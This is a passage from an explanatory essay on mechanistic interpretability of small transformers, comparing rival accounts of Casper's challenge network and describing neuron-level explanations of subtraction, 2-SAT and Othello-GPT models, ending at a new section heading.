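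The neurons therefore have little left to do. The pairs with label 1 fill a corner of the plot, which a single straight line can't separate from the rest. The output weights can separate the labels only with a straight line, so the MLP has to transform the space nonlinearly first. In principle, one neuron would be enough, because if p and q are the amounts by which a pair exceeds the two thresholds, then p − ReLU(p − q) is the smaller of the two, which is positive only when both are. The trained network spreads the job over 1,024 neurons, which may be why ablating neurons didn't help. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't assign a role to any of them.

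### Testing the explanation

One test added random vectors to the vector before the MLP and checked whether the two lines still predicted the network's answer. The predictions held for small additions but quickly failed for larger ones. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn considered this reasonable, since large additions produce vectors that don't normally occur in the network, and the MLP only approximates an AND.

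They also used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They made the swaps in the full network, with its normal attention, and loosened the restrictions step by step:

| What they swapped between inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything except the three main directions | 99.3% |
| Everything except the two main directions | 97.1% |
| Also the values along those two directions, between inputs on the same side of the threshold | 94.1% |
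| Also either value without restriction, if the other is below its threshold | 94.1% |

They describe the scores as accuracy on the true labels, with 98.6% as the maximum. One score exceeds that maximum, so the table probably shows agreement with the network's own labels, which is how they define performance elsewhere. In that case, the explanation loses about six points, slightly more than the four they report.

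The last row is the best evidence for an AND. If one condition fails, the answer should be 0 whatever the other value is, and replacing that other value at random did not reduce accuracy further. The final 94.1% is also far above the 57% from always answering 0. However, the test starts from the vector before the MLP, so it shows which information in that vector matters but not how the attention layer put it there or which neurons use it.

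### A second account, with readable neurons

Rick Goldstein spent weeks on the same network after the solution came out and Casper published the rule. Goldstein suspected that the solution had missed some things and might be mostly wrong. He thought the network stores a cutoff for each row and compares it with y. For x = 40, the cutoff would be 64.5, and the label would change where y passes it.

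To see whether such a method could work, Goldstein (2023) built a transformer by hand, which he describes in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*. It has two attention heads and 26 neurons. One head copies the cutoffs for x to the third position, and the other copies y. Of the neurons, 24 each compare y with one cutoff, and the last two handle rows in which every label is the same. The transformer reproduces the rule on every pair, although Goldstein had to add a step he hadn't expected.

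The handmade network shows that a transformer can work this way but not that Casper's network does, and Goldstein's comparison of the two made him slightly less confident that it does. He trained linear probes on the vector before the MLP to predict each network's answers. The probe was right on 85.2% of pairs for the trained network and 75.5% for the handmade one. After he changed how the handmade network combines x and y, its figure rose to 84.0%, but matching one number is weak evidence that the networks share a mechanism.

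Goldstein then plotted how much each neuron in the trained network contributes directly to the difference between the two logits, over all pairs, and picked out four neurons. One pushes toward 1 across whole rows, one toward 1 at the right-hand ends of certain rows, and the other two toward 0 at the left-hand or right-hand ends. Adding up these four contributions, with the residual stream and all other neurons set to zero, matched the full network's answers on 98.7% of pairs.

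Goldstein deliberately chose these four neurons out of 1,024, and most of the other neurons with a noticeable effect fall into the same four groups, apart from a small fifth group. The result shows that the four are sufficient, but not that the network relies on them in particular. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, since a computation that researchers identify may be only one of several that together produce a behaviour.

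To understand why a neuron covers some rows and not others, Goldstein also had to go back to the embeddings. Neuron 877, for instance, pushes toward 0 at the right-hand ends of some rows where the boundary should follow the line x + y = 133, from step 4 of the rule. For these rows, the neuron's input from x rises roughly with x, its input from y rises roughly with y, and their sum stays fairly constant along the line, as it would need to for the neuron's threshold to follow that line. However, Goldstein already knew the rule when he looked for the line, and he wondered whether he was overfitting. The line x + y = 134 seemed to fit even better.

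### Where the two accounts agree

The two accounts are similar, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's lists can hold Goldstein's cutoffs. For any row, a(x) is a fixed number, so the first condition, a(x) + b(y) > s, becomes b(y) > s − a(x). If b rises with y, this condition holds when y is above a cutoff that depends on x. For example, if b(y) = y, d(y) = −y and both thresholds are zero, setting a(16) = −1.5 and c(16) = 48.5 gives label 1 to exactly the values of y from 2 to 48 in row 16, as the rule requires.

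If the lists rise or fall steadily, though, two conditions allow only one unbroken stretch of label 1 in each row, and row 39 has two. This may be why scrubbing scored higher with a third direction left in place. It would also fit Goldstein's count of mistakes. The network makes none in rows with a single label, some in rows where the label changes once, and more where it changes twice.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected nothing interesting in the varying attention patterns and regarded them as basically noise, but Goldstein disagrees. When he fixed the attention weights of every head except head 2, the network's agreement with the original rose from 92.9% to 97.1%. With heads 2 and 4 both left free, it was 98.9%. Linear probes could recover x perfectly from the vector before the MLP but y only 78% of the time. He therefore thinks that these heads, mainly head 2, bring in a noisy version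 of y. His ablations are good evidence that the variation in these heads matters, though they don't establish what information it carries. The scrubbing result doesn't conflict with this, because it doesn't show how the vector was produced.

Two different accounts of one network are not unusual. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then exhaustively listed its possible explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another. Goldstein drew a similar lesson from the challenge, writing that if his account is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed as a check.

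### Interpolation or a program?

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the network without recovering the rule. He accepted their argument that the rule would be intractable to find. He thought the network labels a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs instead of running a coherent algorithm, and that clean results like the one on modular addition may have misled people into thinking networks generally learn neat programs. If networks mostly interpolate, he argued, researchers should expect little progress toward thorough explanations of larger models on tasks not chosen for convenience. He also saw a problem for people who hope to learn about the world by studying a model's internals, since a good explanation of this model revealed little about the rule behind its data.

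Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't regard this as a loss for mechanistic interpretability. They wanted to know what the model was doing and had found out most of it, and they didn't expect the original rule to improve predictions of the model's behaviour. This seems right, because the rule fails to predict the network's output on the 1.4% of pairs that the network mislabels, and an explanation of the network should cover those too. Casper agreed that it was no general loss, and he had designed the challenge partly to show how hard it is to recover a rule. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's reply doesn't address his other worry, that such an explanation may not teach anyone about the subject the model was trained on.

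Casper also asked why the mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries when the network had learned the irregular bars so well, and he considered this unsolved. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had shown that fixing the attention mostly breaks pairs close to one of the two thresholds. Goldstein thinks the network hasn't learned to count exactly in y. When he added random noise to the values for y in his handmade network, errors also appeared near the boundaries, though not in quite the same places. Memorisation is another possible reason. Each row has about 56 training pairs, plenty to learn its general pattern. But the two cells on either side of a label change are both in the training half only about a quarter of the time, so the network often has to guess exactly where the label changes.

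Goldstein proposed a middle position: the network has a coherent method for colouring rows but finds the cutoffs approximately, by interpolation. This fits the evidence best. The two conditions and the AND form a small procedure, but the lists they work on look memorised. Goldstein suspected that longer training, or training on all the pairs, might make the lists smoother, but he hadn't tested this.

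*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, argues more broadly against Casper's conclusion. It defines a program as a combination of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, and suggests that training searches for simple programs that fit the data. It answers the objection that most networks look messy with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study a games console's processor one transistor at a time and see a mess, although the chip is running a program. On this view, modular addition is exceptional only in being easy to read. The essay concedes that the clean cases are rare and can't settle the question. But if a messy network may always hide a program in an unfamiliar format, failing to find one is never evidence against the hypothesis.

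One can also judge an explanation without deciding what counts as a program. The Alignment Research Center, which released a set of tiny networks called *AlgZoo* in 2026, treats an explanation as a way to work out a model's performance from its structure instead of by sampling its answers. For a network with 10 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, this method gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. For a network with 432 parameters that does the same task with ten numbers, the researchers could interpret five of the 16 neurons but couldn't derive the accuracy. They had also built a network by hand that was 99% accurate, against 95.3% for the trained one, but, as with Goldstein's, most of its neurons had no known counterpart in the trained network. Casper's transformer is much larger, with more than 260,000 weights in its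 MLP alone.

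## Subtraction and satisfiability: neurons described by simple rules

Goldstein could see which rows each of the four neurons in Casper's transformer acted on, but found no short rule for when each neuron was active. Researchers did find such rules in two other small transformers. In one, a neuron's input rises with the amount by which b exceeds a. In the other, a neuron is active if a logical formula is true in one of a few specific cases.

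### Subtraction: plus unless the neurons object

One researcher trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons to subtract one number between 0 and 99 from another. Given a problem such as 46 − 16 =, the model outputs a sign and then a number, here + and 30. The sign for zero is +. The model predicts the sign at the equals sign and gets it right on 98.5% of problems.

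The researcher plotted each sign's logit on a grid of a and b. Where a is larger than b, the plus logit is about 20 and the minus logit stays flat. As b moves further above a, the plus logit falls linearly and the minus logit rises by about the same amount. The output weights are consistent with this, since the two signs' directions in the neuron-logit map are about 150 degrees apart, so a neuron that raises one sign's logit tends to lower the other's.

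The same kind of grid for each neuron's input, before the ReLU, showed two main patterns. Some neurons have stripes like those in modular addition. Others have a smooth slope that rises toward the corner where b is much larger than a, and many neurons mix the two. The slope comes from the attention heads. One head attends only to a and another only to b, and each adds an amount roughly proportional to its number. The two amounts have opposite signs, so the neuron receives the difference. The researcher fitted every neuron's input with a straight line:

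$$n(a,b)=c_1(a-b)+c_2$$

For neuron 17, $c_1=-0.024$ and $c_2=0.126$. On 46 − 16 the difference is 30, so the input is −0.594 and the ReLU outputs 0. On 16 − 46 the input is 0.846, so the neuron is active.

When the researcher removed the information about which numbers a and b were, the logit for plus was 18.6 and the logit for minus was 6.2. Accuracy dropped to 50.5%, the share of problems where the answer is zero or more. The network therefore predicts plus by default, and neurons like 17 have to overcome a lead of 12.4 when b is larger.

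The table illustrates how they could. It uses the measured defaults and the measured line for neuron 17, but it treats all the sloping neurons as if they were copies of neuron 17 and uses made-up totals for their output weights, 45 for minus and −45 for plus.

| Problem | Neuron's input | Activation | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 − 16 | −0.594 | 0 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| 46 − 46 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 12.9 | 11.9 |
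| 45 − 46 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| 16 − 46 | 0.846 | 0.846 | −19.5 | 44.3 |

The minus logit overtakes the plus logit at the right point only because the neuron is already active when a and b are equal. Its activation doesn't reach zero until a exceeds b by more than 5. The researcher's summary of the algorithm gets the shape of the logits right but leaves out this early activation, describing both logits as flat until b passes a and sloping from there. If that were the case, with the slope in the table, the network would give 45 − 46 a plus sign, and the minus logit wouldn't be larger until b exceeded a by 6.

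The researcher counted a neuron as important for the sign if the absolute value of its $c_1$ was above 0.001, and 270 of the 512 neurons met this threshold. Setting the other 242 to zero left the accuracy at 98.5%. Replacing the inputs of all 512 neurons with their fitted lines lowered it only to 97.9%. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of substitution for modular addition, but this one comes before the ReLU.

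Setting the 270 important neurons to zero lowered the accuracy to 12.7%, which is surprisingly low. If these neurons only raised minus above a default of plus, the network without them would always answer plus and be right half the time. They probably also supply part of that default, since zeroing a neuron removes the constant amount it adds as well as the part that depends on a and b. This is consistent with the account of the slopes, but it suggests that these neurons do more for the sign than detect that b is larger.

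### The number after the sign

Once the sign is known, the network can subtract the smaller number from the larger, which is an easier problem. One head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller, so the sign determines which head attends to a and which to b. When the researcher forced these two heads to attend exactly this way and switched off the other two, the loss fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

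The neurons' inputs at this position need a longer formula than they do for the sign. Each input is a linear function of the difference plus a wave in a and a wave in b, and each neuron's waves have one of three frequencies. The linear term matters most in some neurons and the waves in others. Replacing all the inputs with these formulas lowered accuracy from 99.94% to 99.92%.

The researcher had less success explaining the neurons' outputs. They tried to approximate the ReLU's output with the terms known from modular addition (a wave in a, a wave in b and their product) plus the linear part. Replacing the activations with this approximation cut accuracy to 19.8%. Multiplying the product term by 2π brought it back to 98.8%, but the researcher had no derivation for that factor and wasn't satisfied with the explanation. Since a ReLU is a fixed function, a correct formula for its input determines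 its output, so the failure lies in the simplified account of how the activations produce an answer. The researcher was about 85% confident of having found the right algorithm.

The model uses the same 512 neurons at both positions, but neuron 17's role differs between them. At the equals sign, it helps choose the answer's sign, and one position later it raises the logits of small and large numbers and lowers those in between.

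Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, explain how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers, but only at the level of attention heads. They describe its MLP as a memorised table of 60 cases but did not test this. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), also studies components larger than neurons, though its ablations are unusually strict because the researchers predict how each ablation should change the answer.

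### The 2-SAT problem

The second model decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas contain variables that are either true or false, and each formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. In 2-SAT, every clause joins two variables, or their negations, with "or". A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Take these three clauses:

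(x0 or x1) and (not x0 or x1) and (not x1 or x2)

Three variables have eight possible assignments. A clause fails only if both of its halves are false, so each clause here rules out two of the eight.

| Clause | Values of x0, x1, x2 that it rules out |
|---|---|
| x0 or x1 | FFF, FFT |
| not x0 or x1 | TFF, TFT |
| not x1 or x2 | FTF, TTF |

FTT and TTT are left, so the formula is satisfiable. A fourth clause, (not x1 or not x2), would rule out both and make it unsatisfiable. Checking every assignment takes twice as long with each extra variable. 2-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, but with few variables, checking every assignment is good enough.

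*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer transformer trained on random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. The network reads each formula as 41 tokens and, at the last token, a colon, outputs *s* for satisfiable or *u* for unsatisfiable. It classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. There are more than 10^15 such formulas, too many to record a neuron's activation on every one, as one can with 12,769 pairs of numbers.

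### A parser and an evaluator

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer parses the formula and the second evaluates it. In the first layer, the second variable of each clause attends mostly to itself and to the variable just before it, so the vector at that position can represent the whole clause. In the second layer, the four heads at the colon attend mostly to these ten positions, collecting the ten clauses in one place. The 512 neurons of the second layer's MLP then test the formula at the colon against different assignments of the variables.

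A ReLU neuron could test whether one assignment satisfies a formula. In a handmade version, each clause that fails under the assignment contributes −1 to the neuron's input, every other clause contributes 0, and the bias is 1. The activation is then 1 if no clause fails and 0 otherwise. Five variables have 32 assignments, so 32 such neurons would cover all of them, and the formula would be satisfiable exactly when at least one neuron was active.

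In the trained network, only 34 of the 512 neurons evaluate the formula, close to the number in the handmade version, but they don't match the assignments one to one. Attention patterns didn't reveal what each neuron does, so Palumbo and colleagues used decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the last answer gives a prediction. An algorithm builds the tree from examples, picking at each step the question that best separates them. Here the questions are about which assignments make the formula true, and the tree predicts whether the neuron is active. The researchers also wrote simpler rules that use only "or", so that a neuron is active if the formula is true under any assignment on its list.

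A rule with "or" in it can't be exact if the heads weight all ten clauses equally. Consider a neuron that should be active when a formula is true under either of two assignments, all variables true or all variables false. Four formulas share eight clauses that hold under both assignments and differ in the other two:

| The two remaining clauses | All true | All false | Neuron should be |
|---|---|---|---|
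| (x0 or x1), (x0 or x2) | works | fails | active |
| (not x0 or not x1), (not x0 or not x2) | fails | works | active |
| (x0 or x1), (not x0 or not x1) | fails | fails | silent |
| (x0 or x2), (not x0 or not x2) | fails | fails | silent |

Together, the first two rows contain the same four clauses as the last two. The neuron's input is a sum over clauses, so its inputs on the first two formulas add up to the same total as its inputs on the last two. The neuron therefore can't be above its threshold on both of the first two formulas and below it on both of the last two. A single ReLU can't compute XOR for the same reason. A neuron with several assignments on its list must either make some mistakes, which other neurons have to correct, or get help from uneven attention. It therefore makes sense that the researchers learned the rules from examples and measured how often the rules fail.

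### Four axioms for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues also wanted a general standard for such explanations, because earlier researchers had each chosen their own tests. They took the idea from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by running a simplified version of them. The explanation has to be a program divided into the same number of steps as the network. One kind of translation turns the network's activations after a given step into the terms of the explanation, such as "these ten clauses" or "neuron active", and another turns those terms back into activations that the rest of the network can use.

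The four axioms differ in whether one runs the explanation from the beginning or tests a single step of it, and in whether one compares the intermediate results or the network's final answer.

| | Compare the state after the step | Put the result back and compare the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation runs from the start up to this step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| Explanation replaces this step only | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

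For the evaluating neurons, axiom 2 tests whether the rules correctly predict which neurons are active, given the clauses read from the network's own activations. Axiom 1 makes the same check with clauses from the explanation's own parser, so parser mistakes count too. Axiom 4 tests whether the network still gives its original answer when the predicted activations replace its own. Axiom 3 makes this check with activations that the explanation computes starting from the formula's text. Each axiom requires agreement with probability at least 1 − ε on formulas drawn at random, where ε is the explanation's error rate.

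One tests an account by running formulas and counting how often it disagrees with the network. Palumbo and colleagues put confidence intervals around the error rates, and report that at those rates their account of the 2-SAT network meets all four axioms. The formulas need no labels, because the test compares the account with what the network does, including its mistakes.

Testing single steps differs from testing from the start because errors can accumulate. If an explanation has three steps and each is right on 95% of inputs, the whole chain may be right on as few as 85%. The researchers say that the evidence of Nanda and colleagues on modular addition resembles axioms 2 and 4 but that nothing in it corresponds to 1 and 3. This is a little strict, because the polynomials that Nanda and colleagues substituted for most of the neurons were functions of a and b, so the substitution already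 skipped everything before the MLP. But they left the remaining neurons as they were, and they never ran their account from the embeddings to the answer using only its own intermediate results.

Axioms 1 and 2 check that a feature has the value the explanation gives it, while causal scrubbing checks only the network's output. However, axioms 3 and 4 replace real activations with ones built from the explanation, so a correct explanation can fail them for the same reason that ablating with zeros or averages can mislead.

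Comparing intermediate results can also make an explanation look better than it is. On a random formula with ten clauses, any given assignment makes all ten true only about 6% of the time, so the rule "never active" would be right about 94% of the time for a neuron that tests a single assignment. The rule would do much worse under axiom 4 if the network relied on that neuron, because half the formulas are satisfiable and the final answers would change. The translations are another weakness because they resemble probes, and a powerful translation may compute a feature that the network never does.

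Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient, and they left two more informal ones for later work. None of the four requires the explanation to be short. A table listing the activations for every possible formula would satisfy them all with no error, but nobody could read it. Palumbo and colleagues leave out readability because they think it is subjective and differs from field to field. The study of numerical integration in modular addition instead judged an explanation by how much computation it saves, a test that such a table would fail.

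## Othello: one neuron followed in detail

Palumbo and colleagues used an algorithm to find rules for 34 neurons. A year earlier, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) had studied a single neuron by hand in a network trained on the board game Othello. The neuron, L5N1393, is number 1393 in layer 5, counting both from zero. Nanda applied most of the standard methods to it. The results were largely consistent about what the neuron detects, but two didn't fit.

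### The game and the network

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

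In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. It has eight layers, each with 2,048 neurons, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token. The network's only task is to predict the next move, and it was not given the rules or shown a board. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move, good or bad, the same probability.

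The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

### Mine, theirs or blank

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the residual stream. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons got as few as 1.7% wrong. This suggested that no simple set of directions represents the board, which would have made neurons harder to understand from their input weights, since a neuron's input is a dot product with one direction. According to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted that the model did have a linear representation and that the nonlinear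 probe was doing extra computation on it. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

Olah was right. The network predicts the moves of both players in turn, and it represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose a square's coordinate along some direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc then gives +1 before black's moves and −1 before white's, and a white disc does the reverse. A linear probe for "black" can't use this coordinate, because discs of either colour give both values equally often. A nonlinear probe can combine the coordinate with whose turn it is, which amounts to computing XOR.

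Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, theirs or blank. The probes were 99% accurate by layer 4 and 99.6% at best. Linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

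A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. They added a multiple of a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer, for instance turning a disc from theirs into mine, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc by pushing its square toward blank, the averages were 0.02 and 2.73. Later layers therefore use these directions to choose moves.

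The network's internal board does not account for every prediction. From about move 30, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, increasingly often as the game went on. One possible reason is that most blank squares are legal late in the game, so a cruder method may be enough. Changing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

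Other networks also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and that their board features were very similar.

### How Nanda found the neuron

Nanda labels the rows A to H from the top and the columns 0 to 7 from the left. He found the neuron before the probe. He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and made a copy that differed only in the last move, G0 instead of H0. This change made C0, a legal move in the original, illegal. He then ran the network on the altered game, swapped in activations from the original, and measured how much of the difference in C0's logit each swap recovered.

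The MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered more than any other layers. Nanda then tried single neurons, starting with those whose activations differed most between the two games. Restoring L5N1393 alone recovered 75% of the difference.

This is a striking result for one neuron out of more than 16,000. But when Nanda made the opposite swap, putting activations from the altered game into the original, he found no single neuron that was essential. This didn't surprise him, because Li and colleagues had trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which encourages backups. The neuron's direct effect on C0's logit was also much smaller than 75%. Part of the recovery came from layer 7, where some neurons that normally lower C0's logit strongly became much less active after the swap. Nanda guessed that these neurons also exist to cope with dropout. If so, some of the 75% was a reaction to an unusual combination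 of activations, and the neuron contributes less in an ordinary game.

Nanda next ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. In some, D1 was black and E2 was white, and in others the colours were reversed. Within any one game, the neuron was active only on alternate moves. When Nanda relabelled the discs as "mine" for the player to move and "theirs" for the opponent, D1 was always theirs and E2 always mine. This gave him the idea that linear probes had failed only because they were trained to detect black and white, and he trained new ones straight away.

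Nanda used the new probes to interpret the neuron's input weights, which line up with the directions for C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine. The 124 probe directions, 64 for mine or theirs and 60 for blank, lie in a space of 512 dimensions and explain 64% of the neuron's input weights. If that figure is a share of squared length, a random direction would score about 24%, so the match is far better than chance but leaves about a third of the weights unexplained. The weights also agree with the positions that activate the neuron most strongly. This agreement is evidence even though the neuron had suggested the probe, because Nanda trained the probe on every square without using the neuron, and nothing in that training favoured D1 or E2.

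### Why the pattern makes C0 legal

C0 is on the left edge of the board, in the third row from the top. The diagonal down and to the right from C0 runs through D1, E2, F3 and G4 to H5 on the bottom edge. If C0 is blank, the opponent holds D1, and the player to move holds E2, then a disc on C0 traps the one on D1, so the move is legal whatever the rest of the board looks like.

| D1 | E2 | F3 | Does this diagonal make C0 legal? |
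|---|---|---|---|
| theirs | mine | anything | Yes, the move flips D1 |
| theirs | theirs | mine | Yes, the move flips D1 and E2 |
| theirs | blank | anything | No, nothing closes the line |
| mine | anything | anything | No, there is no disc to trap next to C0 |

A neuron can test the first row of the table with a simple sum. Suppose C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine each add 1 to its input, and the bias is −2. The input is then above zero only if all three hold. The neuron's output weights should then raise the logit for C0, and they raise it strongly.

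This neuron covers only one of the 16 ways C0 can be legal, counting each direction and each possible number of trapped discs. Over all 60 playable squares, there are 960 such patterns. Nanda suspected superposition because there are so many cases, though he was unsure whether the network needs it. A single layer has 2,048 neurons, enough for one per pattern, which suggests that this part of the task doesn't need superposition. But the network also has to work out the board, and the features for that part are harder to list.

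*othello gpt 1* (2025), a replication on a smaller six-by-six board, describes a neuron of the same kind. Neuron 415 of layer 5 detects "F2 blank, F3 theirs, F4 mine" and raises the logit for F2. The evidence comes only from the neuron's weights, but it suggests that L5N1393 isn't specific to one training run.

### The evidence that doesn't fit

The output weights of L5N1393 also slightly raise the logit for D1. This makes no sense if the neuron detects that the opponent has a disc on D1, because nobody can play on an occupied square. Nanda called the two findings "wildly inconsistent". The extra push is probably harmless, since it is small and the typical log-probability is about −2 for a legal move and −11 for an illegal one. It may come from overlap between directions, as the residual stream has to hold both the board and the move predictions in the same 512 dimensions, or the neuron may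 have another role. Nanda didn't determine which.

To find out whether the neuron does anything else, he plotted separate histograms of its activations for positions with and without the diagonal pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, which is evidence against an unrelated second role. But the pattern alone doesn't guarantee a high activation. In many other positions with the pattern, the activation was negative, so the neuron was effectively off.

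The strongest examples could not have revealed this. They show what is on the board when the neuron is active, and the question here is how often the neuron is active when the pattern is on the board. These made-up numbers for 3,000 positions show the difference:

| | Strongly active | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 30 | 30 |
| Pattern absent | 0 | 2,940 |

All 30 of the strongest examples contain the pattern, but the neuron misses half the positions where the pattern occurs. Adding more of the strongest examples wouldn't reveal these misses, because the new examples would also come from the left-hand column.

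The full histogram is easy to produce for Othello because a short program can replay random games and check the three squares. Nanda points out that without such a program, a researcher can only label a few examples by hand at each activation level.

Nanda suspected that the neuron detects a more specific version of the pattern, with a condition he had missed. The unexplained third of its input could include such a condition. The neuron also sums all its inputs, so many small weights on other squares could together push it below its threshold even when the three main squares are right. His next steps would have been to compare the most positive and most negative positions that contain the pattern, refine the description, and then ablate the neuron to see whether C0's logit fell as predicted. He left these steps to others. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen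 and colleagues, 2025) later used this pattern as the example query for an automatic search.

### Neurons that seemed to detect blank squares

Nanda also describes nearly publishing a wrong explanation. He took the layer-4 neurons whose activations varied most and compared their output weights with the probe's directions for blank squares. Each neuron seemed to write "this square is blank" for one particular square. The plot of this comparison was so clean that he put it in a draft.

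But these neurons would have had no obvious use in layer 4, because the network can identify blank squares earlier. A played square never becomes empty again, so one attention layer can work out which squares are blank by collecting the earlier moves. The later paper by Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network does this early. A probe could tell blank from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the attention heads of layer 0, before any MLP had run.

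Nanda traced the error to the probe. He had trained it on the residual stream after layer 6, where the network has already worked out much of what is legal. Only blank squares can be legal, so a high logit for a square is good evidence that it is blank, and the probe had apparently learned to use this. Its blank direction for a square therefore overlapped with the output direction for playing there. The layer-4 neurons matched the output directions even more closely, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, so they were most likely helping to choose legal moves.

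He left open whether the overlap came from the probe or from the network, which might represent "blank" and "legal" in similar directions because a square must be blank to be a legal move. The six-by-six replication found a similar overlap. Its output direction for A1 was close to the probe directions for A1 blank, B2 theirs and C3 mine, which together form one of the patterns that make A1 legal.

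The same problem affects the account of L5N1393, because Nanda read its input weights with the same probe. The part of its input that looks like "C0 blank" could partly be a signal from earlier layers that C0 is probably legal. The histogram shows that C0 is blank when the neuron is strongly active, but this doesn't distinguish between the two signals. The labels for D1 and E2 are somewhat safer, since Nanda had already found them in the strongest examples without a probe.

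### What a board game can show about language models

Nanda's goal was to reverse-engineer language models, and he discusses whether studying Othello is a good way to do that. He sees a trade-off between tractability and relevance. Toy tasks allow quick progress, but a researcher can easily spend months on a puzzle that is irrelevant to real models. He gives the example of his own work on grokking in modular addition, which he enjoyed but thought "just not very relevant" to language models.

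He suggested two ways to avoid this trap. A researcher can start from a specific question about language models and choose a toy model that is well suited to studying it. Or they can choose a toy model that resembles language models in general and try to understand as much of it as possible, hoping that the principles carry over. He regarded Othello-GPT as a bet on the second approach.

Othello-GPT resembles models trained on modular addition mainly in that it is also a transformer that learns to predict the next token from a sequence. Its task is much richer, with many interacting parts. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and must work out the board at every point in the game in parallel. Nanda expected that studying how it does this would teach him something about how transformers carry out such algorithms. Because the board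 is represented in the middle of the network, researchers can also study separately how early layers compute it and how later layers use it. He thought this approach would be essential for large models, where tracing a whole computation from input to output is hopeless.

Othello-GPT also differs substantially from language models. Othello has 60 possible moves and strict rules, whereas text has a huge vocabulary and much looser rules. The current board contains everything about the past that matters for legality, and a conversation has no comparable summary. Nanda estimated that the network uses about 128 of its 512 residual dimensions to represent the board, which is worthwhile because every prediction depends on it. A language model would rarely benefit enough from one such representation to give it so many dimensions. Nanda also thought Othello-GPT was probably larger than its task requires,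 which would reduce its need for superposition, while language models are always too small for their task.

Nanda didn't expect to find Othello-GPT's circuits in GPT-3, and he thought the analogy to language models might be too weak for the work to be worthwhile. He valued the model mostly for existence proofs, since finding a mechanism there makes it more plausible that language models have it too. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because the researchers may not have looked hard enough. L5N1393 is likewise an example of a transformer neuron that roughly tests a readable condition, but it provides little evidence about how common such neurons are in a network trained on text.

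His team has since become more sceptical of toy models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by the Google DeepMind interpretability group that Nanda leads, leaves them out of the settings it recommends for open-ended research. The group wrote that toy models are so artificial and so far from the most advanced systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It didn't rule such projects out but holds them to a higher standard. The same statement uses Othello's linear board representation as an example of interpretability tools turning up a hypothesis that nobody would have thought of. In this case the hypothesis came from L5N1393, which Nanda never finished describing. The neuron switched between black and white on alternate moves, and this led him to the right probe for the whole board.

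## Othello: describing every neuron with decision trees

L5N1393 is one of more than 16,000 neurons in Othello-GPT. In 2024, four researchers whom Nanda mentored looked for a general account of the rest. They split the network's task into working out the board from the list of moves and finding the legal moves from the board. They thought the network probably does the first part with "a bag of independent heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Each heuristic is a rule about a small part of the board that is often, but not always, right. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a more compact algorithm.

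### A rule for one column

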